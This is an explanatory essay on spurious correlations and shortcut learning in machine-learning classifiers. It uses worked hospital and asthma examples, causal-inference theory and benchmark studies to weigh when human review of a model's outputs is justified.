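# Human oversight of pattern-finding AI systems and the detection of spurious correlations in deployed models

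## What a spurious correlation is and why training does not remove it

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It might sort chest scans into "ill" or "healthy", emails into "spam" or "not spam", or loan applications into "will repay" or "will default". In machine learning, developers collect examples whose correct category, called the label, they already know. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible, so nobody has to write the sorting rule by hand. Models built this way are pattern-finding systems because their behaviour comes from fitting statistical relationships in data, whatever else they may have learned in the process.

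A feature is any property of an input that might help to predict the label. In a table of loan applications, the features are the columns. Images and texts have no columns, and a neural network turns each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for similar inputs. The embedding can encode a feature that no developer named, such as the grain of a particular scanner, and that feature can affect the output.

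The training distribution is the population from which the training examples come. An environment is a source of data with its own conditions, such as one hospital, one year or one scanner. A distribution shift occurs when the cases a model is used on differ from its training cases. Many shifts are harmless, and the harmful ones break a relationship the model relies on.

The usual illustration of a spurious correlation is Clever Hans, a horse whose owner showed him around Germany in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers to arithmetic questions with his hoof, and an official commission found no trickery. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not. *The Clever Hans Mirage*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Xie and colleagues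 (2024), compares him to a model that recognises cows by the grass they stand on.

### A worked example: the hospital tag

Suppose a hospital supplies 1,000 chest scans, 500 from ill patients and 500 from healthy ones. Staff put a small tag on scans from the emergency ward, where most of the ill patients arrive, so the tag appears on 475 of the ill scans and 25 of the healthy ones. A rule that classifies a scan as ill only if it has the tag gets 475 ill and 475 healthy scans right, which is 95%. A second rule uses a shadow on the lungs, which appears in 425 of the ill scans and 75 of the healthy ones, and gets 85% right. Training scores a model only on its agreement with the labels, so it favours the rule based on the tag.

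Now take the two rules elsewhere, always with half the patients ill.

| Where the scans come from | Tag rule | Lung rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital, training scans | 95% | 85% |
| Training hospital, new scans | 95% | 85% |
| A hospital that tags every scan | 50% | 85% |
| A hospital that tags no scans | 50% | 85% |

Although the numbers above are invented, the situation has occurred in practice. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that did well on scans from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The hospital was a confounder because it influenced both the feature (the token) and the label (how many patients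 had pneumonia), so the two were correlated without one causing the other.

### The definition, and a trap in it

The correlation between a feature A and the label Y is spurious if P(Y | A, E), the probability of the label given the feature in environment E, differs between the training environment and others where the model will be used. For example, P(ill | tag) is 475/500 = 0.95 at the first hospital and 500/1,000 = 0.50 at the hospital that tags everything.

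The definition needs the second environment. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, counts a feature as spuriously correlated whenever P(Y | A) differs from P(Y) in the training data. This test works for finding candidates, but it also flags the lung shadow, because the shadow raises the probability of illness from 0.50 to 0.85.

A naive reading of the definition can also label a genuine feature as spurious. Suppose the lung rule moves to a screening clinic where only 10% of patients are ill. The shadow still appears in 85% of the ill and 15% of the healthy, yet P(ill | shadow) falls from 0.85 to 0.085/(0.085 + 0.135), or about 0.39, though nothing about lungs has changed. To avoid this error, the comparison must either hold the share of ill patients fixed, as the table does, or condition on the label instead of the feature. *Large Learning Rates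 Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) uses the second approach, checking whether P(A | Y), the frequency of the feature among cases with a given label, stays the same. It does for the shadow, but the tag's frequency among healthy patients jumps from 5% to 100%.

Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists competing definitions based on failure outside the training distribution, the absence of a causal link, or fragility under small adversarial changes to the input. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature, such as the tag, as one that gives information about the label beyond what the core feature gives during training, but not in deployment.

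A spurious correlation can exist in the data without a model using it. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, reserve the word "shortcut" for a spurious correlation on which a trained model bases its decisions. The tag correlation is present in the 1,000 scans, but it becomes a shortcut only if the trained model relies on it. An auditor who finds the correlation in a spreadsheet therefore still has to test the model to see whether it does.

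Steinmann and colleagues also separate correlations by origin. Some exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water. Others come from how people gathered the data, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. Careful sampling can prevent only the second kind.

### Why a held-out test does not reveal the problem

Developers normally set aside part of their data at random, train on the rest, and report accuracy on the part the model has not seen. This held-out test is good at catching memorisation, because a model that had only stored the 1,000 scans would fail on new ones.

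A held-out test on new scans from the same hospital cannot catch the tag rule, because the scans come from the same wards with the same tagging habit. The tag rule scores 95% on them too, and the lung rule scores ten points lower, so a team that picks its model by held-out accuracy will wrongly choose the tag rule. Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. The tag rule is wrong on all 25 tagged healthy patients and all 25 untagged ill ones, so its worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst) is zero.

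In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out images with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location and not shape. At least three rules fitted the original data (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on data of the same kind could have shown which one the network had learned.

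### Why training settles on the shortcut

If the tag and the lung shadow err independently among the ill and among the healthy, a tagged scan with clear lungs still comes from an ill patient with probability 0.95 × 0.15 / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85), or about 77%. The best possible classifier for that hospital, even using both features, therefore calls every tagged scan ill, and the shadow changes only its confidence. At the hospital that tags everything, the same classifier calls every patient ill and scores 50%, even though it has learned about lungs.

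Networks also take shortcuts when more complex rules would predict better. The tendency of standard training to find simple rules first is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measured it on artificial data with one simple feature that could be right at most 95% of the time and several complex features that were right 100% of the time. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on new data. Scrambling the simple feature cut their accuracy to 50%, the level of chance, which showed that they had ignored the complex features. When trained without the simple feature, the same networks scored 100%, so they had the capacity to learn the complex ones.

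How simple a feature is depends on the network as well as the data. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily the network can extract it from the input. In their synthetic data, networks could rely on a feature that was more available but less predictive. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. In images, objects that covered more area were more available, which may explain why classifiers so often rely on the background. A bold tag in the corner of a scan is presumably more available than a faint shadow, so a network might rely on the tag even if it predicted the label correctly only 80% of the time.

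In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a task where the true label depends on whether two inputs differ (the "exclusive or", or XOR), while a third input agrees with the label most of the time. They proved that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network in small steps on batches of data, learns to use the third input first and exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, the errors that drive learning shrink, and the true signal stays suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and to zero where it disagrees, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the shortcut were absent. The full proof requires the share of disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For a correlation of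 fixed strength, they offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the learner picks the model that minimises the bits needed to describe the model plus the bits needed to describe the labels with its help. The first number is fixed for a given model and the second grows with the number of examples, so the learner picks a complicated rule only once there are enough examples for the rule to save more bits than its description takes. In the scan example, under the same independence assumption as before, describing 1,000 labels takes about 286 bits given the tag, 610 given the lungs and 205 given both. Adding the lungs to the tag saves 81 bits, which is probably fewer than it takes to describe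 what a lung shadow looks like. At 100,000 scans the saving is about 8,100 bits, which may well be enough. Even then, the learner uses the lungs in addition to the tag, so more scans from the same hospital never produce a rule based on the lungs alone.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which real networks switched features correlated strongly with the predicted sizes (0.976). When the robust feature was the most predictive, networks stopped using the simple shortcut as the data grew. When complicated watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, simplicity bias kept networks relying on the digit at intermediate dataset sizes, but they switched to the watermarks with more data. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) reports a similar reversal with digits and a single misleading pixel. Ordinary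 gradient descent, which has the stronger simplicity bias, did better than a newer training method called Muon when the pixel was faint and worse when it was bright.

### When the data do not decide

The failure caused by the tag is at least predictable, because every model that fits the first hospital's data well will use the tag and then fail at the second hospital. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this a structural failure and give the example of a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous.

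A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. If the lung rule had also scored 95%, the 1,000 scans would provide no basis for choosing between it and the tag rule. Something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training, would determine which rule the model learned.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in that random start. On the standard test, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points, and a copy's standard score barely predicted its pixelated score. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard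 test. Copies of a language model that judged sentence similarity almost equally well differed widely in how far their scores linked occupations to gender. The correlation between those links and actual US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. So finding no problem in one trained copy does not show that another is free of problems, even if the code and data are identical.

### Prediction and cause

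The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Association questions concern what tends to occur together. For example, if a scan from this hospital has a tag, how likely is the patient to be ill? The answer is 95%. Intervention questions concern what happens when someone acts. If a clerk put a tag on a scan chosen at random, how likely is it that the patient is ill? The answer is 50%, because adding a tag does not make anyone ill. Counterfactual questions concern how a particular case might have gone differently. If a patient was ill and the scan had a tag, would the patient still have been ill had the clerk left it off? The answer is yes, but reaching it requires some knowledge of how tags and illnesses come about. Causal understanding, the ability to predict the effects of a change, begins at the second level.

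Ordinary training data are passive records that show which things occur together. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) uses Pearl's notation to explain that observational data alone can be insufficient to distinguish a model that has learned P(Y | X), the association between X and Y, from one that has learned P(Y | do(X)), the effect of setting X directly. Telling them apart then requires an experiment or an assumption about how the data arose.

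A model need not rely only on causes. The shadow on the lungs, like the tag, does not cause the illness. The illness causes the shadow, which is a good predictor because diseased lungs look much alike from one hospital to the next. The link between the tag and the illness depends on a clerical habit, so the tag would keep predicting well at the first hospital as long as staff there tagged only emergency scans.

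## Does a lack of causal understanding make human review necessary?

The tag rule would alarm most people who saw it, and many would conclude that a person should check whatever such a system produces. Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. The system learned only associations.
2. It therefore cannot tell causes from coincidences.
3. When a coincidence ends, the system will fail and nobody will notice.
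4. People have the causal knowledge to notice.
5. So people must review the system's outputs.

Sema Sgaier, Vincent Huang and Grace Charles come close to making the whole argument in an article for the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They warn that predictive algorithms and their users can mistake correlation for causation, with "devastating consequences" in fields such as health care and justice, and they want experts involved throughout. But these experts would mostly help to build and interpret causal models rather than approve outputs one at a time. In *One Thing Leads to Another*, an article from Columbia University's engineering school, Hutson (2021) starts from the first two premises, that most AI finds patterns without understanding why things happen. Hutson opens with the strongest example for the argument, a model that rated asthma patients as low risk.

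### The asthma case

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, their risk was much higher.

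Suppose a hospital sends all its asthmatic patients to intensive care and 8% of them die, while 11% of its other patients die. If the asthmatics were treated at home, 25% would die. A model trained on the hospital's records would give asthmatics a risk of 8% and rank them as safer than other patients. If the hospital therefore treated 1,000 of them at home, 250 would die instead of 80. The model's estimate, P(death | asthma), assumes that asthmatics get their usual intensive care, so the hospital can't use it in place of their risk when treated at home, P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)).

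The asthma rule is harder to detect by testing than the hospital tag rule. A test at a hospital with different tagging habits would expose the tag rule, but the asthma rule would pass at any hospital where doctors rush asthmatics to intensive care. It fails only when somebody acts on it, so deploying the model causes the distribution shift.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says that the pneumonia model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it is used to guide treatment. Insurers want to predict what will happen to patients under the care they already get, and the association in the rule is correct for that purpose.

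The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor) was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features. The team still rejected the networks because, although it knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, it could not interpret the networks and so could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care and therefore appeared to be at low risk. Hutson's statement that the algorithm recommended against admitting asthmatics goes further than the account by Caruana and colleagues, in which the models estimated risk and the team rejected the networks before any clinical trial.

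Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable and more accurate model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It again learned the asthma pattern, and it also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, probably for the same reason. The original researchers had not recognised either of these last two problems.

For this model, the first three premises look right. The evidence on the fourth is mixed, since people with medical knowledge saw at once that the asthma rule was dangerous but missed two similar patterns. As for the conclusion, people found the error by reading the model, not by reviewing its outputs. A doctor who checked outputs would have seen "8%" beside a patient's name, but not that the same patient without asthma would have scored 11%. The doctor might still have refused to send an asthmatic home, which is the kind of judgment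 the fourth premise relies on.

### What passive data can settle

The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, supports the first two premises. It shows that without causal assumptions, observational data, however plentiful, are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, illustrate the problem with chocolate. Countries that eat more of it have more Nobel laureates per head (the correlation is 0.791), presumably because wealth promotes both. In a simplified version of their example, half of all countries are rich. Half of the rich countries eat a lot of chocolate, and half have many laureates, regardless of how much chocolate they eat. Poor countries do neither. A quarter of all countries therefore have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate.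 Making every country eat a lot of chocolate would leave the overall share with many laureates at a quarter.

Now take a rival model in which wealth plays no part. A quarter of countries eat a lot of chocolate, and eating it raises the chance of many laureates from one in six to one in two. This model produces exactly the same table:

| | Many laureates | Few laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Much chocolate | 1/8 | 1/8 |
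| Little chocolate | 1/8 | 5/8 |

Under the rival model, making every country eat chocolate would raise the share of countries with many laureates from a quarter to a half. A learner who sees only the table has no basis for choosing between the two answers.

A classifier trained on scans or patient records is usually in that learner's position, but a language model is not, because its training text includes the results of other people's experiments. It can learn from text that temperature falls with altitude without measuring anything. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the theorem. They conjecture that language models are "causal parrots", which answer a causal question correctly only when their training data contained the answer and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error.

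Testing the conjecture would require finding the relevant causal facts in the training data and showing that reciting them was optimal, which they consider infeasible or at least extremely difficult. They tested only whether models answer correctly. On 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", GPT-3 got 45% right and two other models of its generation got 50% and 20%. The later GPT-4 got all 20 right, but the questions had been online before its training, so it may have seen them. These results fit the parrot account, but they would also fit a model that had learned to chain causes together. The paper's abstract says that language models "cannot be causal", which is a much stronger claim than its evidence supports.

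It is also unclear how much the label should worry a user. A fact is still true when a model only recites it, and a model that had merely read that asthmatics with pneumonia need urgent care would have been an improvement on the 1990s model. But recitation can't answer questions that no text answers, such as why one hospital's clerks tag some scans and not others.

### What robustness requires

The strongest theoretical result on the other side comes from *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of its environment and chooses a decision. They then intervene on the environment's variables, for instance by fixing one at a set value or adding noise to it. They prove that if the agent's decisions are the best possible on average under every such change and every mixture of these changes, an observer can reconstruct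 the environment's causal structure from those decisions alone. The agent must therefore have learned that structure, whatever its design or training.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's prediction changes. In the asthma example, suppose an agent scores a point for each correct prediction of whether an asthmatic patient will die. Someone tells it that a share p of the patients will stay at home and that the rest are certain to die. If the agent uses the correct figure, that 25% of those who stay at home die, it should predict death as long as 0.25p + (1 − p) is above one half, which holds until p reaches two thirds. An observer can work out the 25% from that switching point. An agent that used the 8% from the hospital records would switch at about 0.54 and lose points on every mixture between 0.54 and two thirds. Enough questions of this kind reveal every cause that affects the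 agent's score.

Real agents are not optimal, so Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version of their result. When regret is small, the error in the reconstructed model grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with interventions on all the variables in the environment, although someone may tell it which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect the outcome it is judged on. This last condition allows for a model that only predicts deaths but excludes a hospital that acts on the predictions, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the proof to such cases.

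For the first premise, this means that a system cannot handle every such change if it has learned only associations. It does not establish that any existing system handles them. The result also gives some support to the argument for review, because no training method can produce broad robustness from data that do not determine the causal structure. A classifier trained on one hospital's records has only data of this kind.

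A system that lacks causal understanding will not necessarily fail under the particular changes it meets. The lung rule in the hospital example contains no causal model, but it stays 85% accurate however the clerks use their tags.

A follow-up paper, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), proves that an agent which reliably achieves many goals of several steps must have learned to predict what its actions do. The error in a recovered transition probability P is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where n is the number of steps in the hardest goals and δ is the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 50 steps and 0.03 for goals of 500.

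The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of an environment whose rules stay fixed. Richens and colleagues also prove that the environment's rules cannot be inferred at all from the behaviour of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, even when that behaviour is optimal. A classifier that labels one scan at a time has no multi-step goals, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to have a world model. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees less causal knowledge than the 2024 result. An agent can learn how the environment changes from one moment to the next without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, so achieving new goals takes strictly less causal knowledge than adapting to new environments.

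### Answering causal questions and investigating causes

Theorems about ideal agents don't establish what current systems can do, and high scores on causal questions are weak evidence of causal reasoning. CLadder, a widely used benchmark from 2023, generates yes-or-no questions that require formal causal reasoning, and leading models now regularly score above 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that CLadder's questions contain shortcuts. For example, a model can answer many questions about an average effect by comparing the first two probabilities in the text. A random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy from surface features of the wording and the numbers.

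Clarke and colleagues then deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, both of which formal reasoning needs to reach an answer. The scores of five leading language models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Models that scored high on CLadder also did no better than chance on CounterBench, a newer benchmark with a very similar design. CLadder was meant to test causal understanding, but the high scores were another case of shortcut learning, probably because its questions were in the training data.

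In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent reliance on recall by choosing causes and effects that models could not link without reading the accompanying passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, identified causes about 93% of the time. They scored 82% on questions about the effects of a new action and 72% to 73% on questions about how things might have gone differently. Accuracy fell as the questions moved up Pearl's three levels, but it stayed far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

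Somebody still had to pose those questions. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) separates answering a causal question from working out what to ask. In the repair half of the benchmark, the output of a simulated production system has dropped, and the model has 15 experiments to find the cause and recommend a fix. It can choose among about 25 controls. Some act on the cause, some only relieve the symptom, and others are harmful or do nothing. The benchmark assigns these roles at random, so the model can't use knowledge of greenhouses or data centres to tell which control matters. Each system also contains a trap, such as a confounder or a treatment that helps one subgroup and harms another.

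An answer counted as a success if the fix achieved at least 90% of the best available improvement and the model also gave a mostly correct account of the causes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, averaged over three runs on 54 systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Scores varied a lot between runs. Sol, for example, scored 43%, 22% and 31% on the same systems.

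In the other half of the benchmark, the model receives a question and gathers data to answer it. Nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on the simplest questions in at least one set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on these questions but almost never repaired a system. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, got only 62% of the simple questions right in a set-up that split the work into separate stages. For both models, performance on one half of the benchmark was a poor guide to performance on the other.

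Chen and colleagues also found that the two GPT-6 models tested a relevant control in the helpful direction in about 90% of cases, but only about half of their investigations tried a fix that worked. The rest usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Once any model had tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct causal account. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes.

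For comparison, the researchers wrote a script that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them in turn. It found a working fix in 51% of the systems, against 53% for GPT-6 Astra, the best model. The script has no understanding, and the benchmark's traps make the correlations it starts from misleading, but it does nearly as well as the model because it checks each correlation by experiment. It could not explain the causes well, and it too failed on systems with two causes.

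These results make it hard to defend a plain yes or no to the first two premises. The best language models can sometimes gather causal evidence and act on it, but they often fail. An image classifier trained on passive records cannot run an experiment at all. The term "pattern-finding system" covers both, so a premise about all such systems is too general for deciding whether a particular model needs review.

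### From coincidence to unnoticed failure

The third premise contains two claims: that the system will fail and that nobody will notice. The first is true only if the system relies on the correlation that stops holding, and a test can establish whether it does.

Systems can also fail while the correlations they rely on still hold. Sgaier, Huang and Charles describe software that US health systems apply to roughly 200 million people to decide who would benefit from extra care. The software predicted future costs as a stand-in for future illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software passed over Black patients who had more chronic illnesses than white patients did. Sgaier, Huang and Charles blame the confusion of correlation with causation. A simpler explanation is that the designers chose the wrong thing to predict. A system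 with a flawless causal model of health spending would have ranked the patients in much the same way.

An organisation's records determine whether anybody notices the failure. In the invented asthma example, a hospital that counted deaths among the first 100 asthmatics it treated at home would expect 8 and find about 25, a gap far too large to be chance. The hospital would easily see the failure, but only after about 17 more people than expected had died. That is a good reason to test the model before use, and it would be just as good a reason to test a model with causal understanding that had one cause wrong.

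### People as the comparison

The fourth premise contrasts human causal knowledge with the machine's lack of it. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short everyday scenes with two possible completions. In one scene, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder" because the soup is not on the stove, but people often answered "warmer".

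People got 71% right on average, where guessing would give 50%, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Details that should not matter changed people's answers. With coffee on the table, 79% of people answered correctly, but with stew, fewer than 1% did. A second group of 70 people tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again, so carelessness does not explain this.

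People and gemma-4-12b, a small open model that scored 61%, tended to do badly on the same types of question (the correlation was 0.89). The stronger models resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people made. Studdiford and Lupyan also switched off components inside the open models. Switching off those that responded to the particular objects in a scene made the models less like people, but switching off those that responded to the abstract relation had much less effect. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and language models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning, though people can also recognize their own errors on reflection.

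Short puzzles about soup differ greatly from a radiologist's work, and specialists have training that these participants did not need. Still, the study undermines the assumption that a reviewer has causal understanding simply by being human. It also raises the worry that reviewers and models may make the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and a reviewer generally misses 30% of errors. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the reviewer would miss 30 of the model's errors, but if the same surface details mislead both, the reviewer might miss 60.

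So the fourth premise is an empirical claim about particular reviewers, the errors they face and the information they have. The only way to settle it is to show reviewers wrong outputs in trials and count how many they catch.

### The case for review that remains

A better argument for review drops the verdict about understanding. It starts from the fact that a model may rely on a link nobody has tested under the conditions of use, and that the resulting errors may be expensive. Review is then worth having if reviewers catch enough of those errors to justify its cost. If e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and correct, L the loss from one error and r the cost of reviewing one case, review pays when e × c × L is greater than r. (This leaves out correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, which count against it.)

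Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases, reviewers catch half of its errors, and each review costs $5. Reviewing 1,000 cases costs $5,000 and prevents 10 errors, so review saves money if the average error costs more than $500. By this measure, review is worthwhile for decisions to send pneumonia patients home, where an error costs far more than $500, but not for film recommendations.

The inequality does not include causal understanding. Causal understanding can affect the estimate of e, since a model trained on passive records is more likely to fail when conditions change, but directly testing what the model relies on gives a better estimate. Hospitals also seek second opinions on the judgements of experienced doctors, even though nobody doubts their causal understanding, because the errors are harmful and a second doctor sometimes catches them.

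### Grounds for oversight other than catching errors

Some reasons for human oversight would remain even if a model made no errors. Sgaier, Huang and Charles discuss the recidivism scores that US courts use to estimate whether a convicted person will offend again. Low income correlates with crime, so people from poor households may receive high scores and be more likely to go to prison. Suppose such a score were perfectly calibrated, so that 60% of the people with a score of 60% reoffended. A defendant could still object that a household's income is no reason to imprison anyone. A more accurate score would not answer this objection, because it is about what a court may count against a person.

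The right to contest a decision requires that the person affected can learn the reasons, supply missing facts and reach someone with the power to change the result. Accountability requires that an identifiable person or body answers for the decision and cannot blame the software. Some laws impose these requirements regardless of the system's error rate.

Handling appeals and catching errors require different arrangements. If 30 people out of 1,000 appeal, a fair process needs 30 careful reviews after the decisions. Catching errors before they do harm means finding the wrong outputs among all 1,000 before the decisions take effect, including those nobody would have appealed. An official who approves every output without checking it serves neither purpose, although the organisation can still report that a human was involved in every decision.

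## Listing the features a model might wrongly rely on

Most tests for shortcuts check one named feature at a time, so an auditor needs a list of suspected features before testing starts. *RoentMod* (2026), a paper about editing chest X-rays, offers a general list for medical images. It includes markers that reveal the ward or hospital, the patient's age, sex and size, and devices such as pacemakers and tubes. A general list won't include the habits of a particular hospital, so the auditor has to study the data and the model to find those.

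### Drawing a causal diagram

A causal diagram is a sketch in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. The auditor draws it with someone who knows the work, such as a radiographer or a loan officer, and traces every route that links the label to the input. For the tagged chest scans, there are two:

- illness → shadow on the lungs → scan
- illness → emergency ward → tag → scan

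The auditor then checks whether each arrow would hold wherever people will use the model. The arrow from the ward to the tag would not, so the tag goes on the list.

A model may wrongly rely on a feature because a confounder links it to the outcome. For example, an elderly person's fall may break a hip, and it also brings the person to the emergency department, which has its own X-ray machine. A model that identifies the machine can then predict a fracture without detecting the fracture itself. Something like this probably happened in the 23,602 hip X-rays from a New York hospital group that Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) studied in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*. They listed five variables about the patient, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 about the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the technician and the priority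 of the order. They chose variables that earlier research had linked to fractures or that other networks had learned to detect.

The diagram should also cover how a case got into the data. In the New York records, patients with fractures were less likely to report pain than other patients, even though hip fractures are painful. One possible reason is that doctors also order hip X-rays for long-standing pain, so many patients without fractures would also be in pain. Another is that the researchers found symptoms by searching doctors' notes, and a doctor who writes "fall" may not write "pain" as well.

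### Reading the record of how the data were made

A good record includes where and when each case was collected, on what equipment, who labelled it and from what evidence, and how it was then processed. The worst problem it can reveal is that the cases for each label came from a different source. Some early COVID-19 classifiers learned from X-rays of infected patients in one dataset and uninfected patients in another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) calls this near worst-case confounding, because anything that distinguishes the two datasets also predicts the label.

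Labeling methods can also encourage shortcuts. Badgeley and colleagues used software to extract fracture labels from radiologists' notes. The radiologists had seen several images and the patient's history, so some images labeled "fracture" may not show one. A model can predict the label on those images only from context.

An auditor who has the data can also rank features by how strongly they predict the label. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bias in the Shadows* for classifiers that identify apps or malware from encrypted internet traffic. They scored every field in the traffic by its adjusted mutual information with the label, which is about 0 when the two are no more related than chance would produce and 1 when each determines the other. They then used their knowledge of network protocols to judge which fields ranked high for no good reason. In the hospital example, the tag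 scores about 0.71 and the lung shadow about 0.39. Both would rank high, and only someone who knows about hospitals could tell which one the model shouldn't rely on.

Wang and colleagues argue that a field must have some association with the label to be a shortcut. This is true of a field used alone, but not of fields used in combination. Suppose the day staff put blue tags on ill patients' scans and red tags on healthy ones, while the night staff do the reverse. If each shift sees equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, neither the tag colour nor the time on the scan predicts illness alone, but together they predict it perfectly. Ranking the fields one at a time would give both a score of zero, so a low score is no reason to drop a suspected field that came from the diagram.

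### Training on the part that should not matter

A partial-input baseline is a new model trained only on a part of the input that should not reveal the label, such as the background of a photograph. If it beats chance, that part contains clues to the label. The method also works for text. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the second sentence alone cannot settle the answer, so if a model trained only on the second sentence beats chance, its wording contains clues. The auditor needs to know which part of the input is relevant, but does not need to suspect a particular feature in advance.

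In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) covered the lungs in 93,203 chest X-rays with a black rectangle and trained models on what remained. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing, was still at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the remaining pixels held more clues than those three facts. Models trained on whole images also did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

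Some of these clues may be legitimate. The study also covered enlarged hearts, which are partly visible outside the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can extend past the edge of a mask. The auditor can use the baseline to decide which region to search, but someone with medical knowledge still has to work out what is there.

In photographs of the eye, the same researchers found little sign of clues to glaucoma outside the optic disc, the part doctors use to diagnose the disease. When a rectangle covered the disc, the AUC was 0.44. But a mask can itself introduce a clue. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc for one class only, the AUC of a model trained on discs alone rose to 1.0. Masks should therefore have the same size and shape for every class. Even a well-made mask can't expose a clue that covers the whole image, such as scanner grain, because the relevant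 part contains it too.

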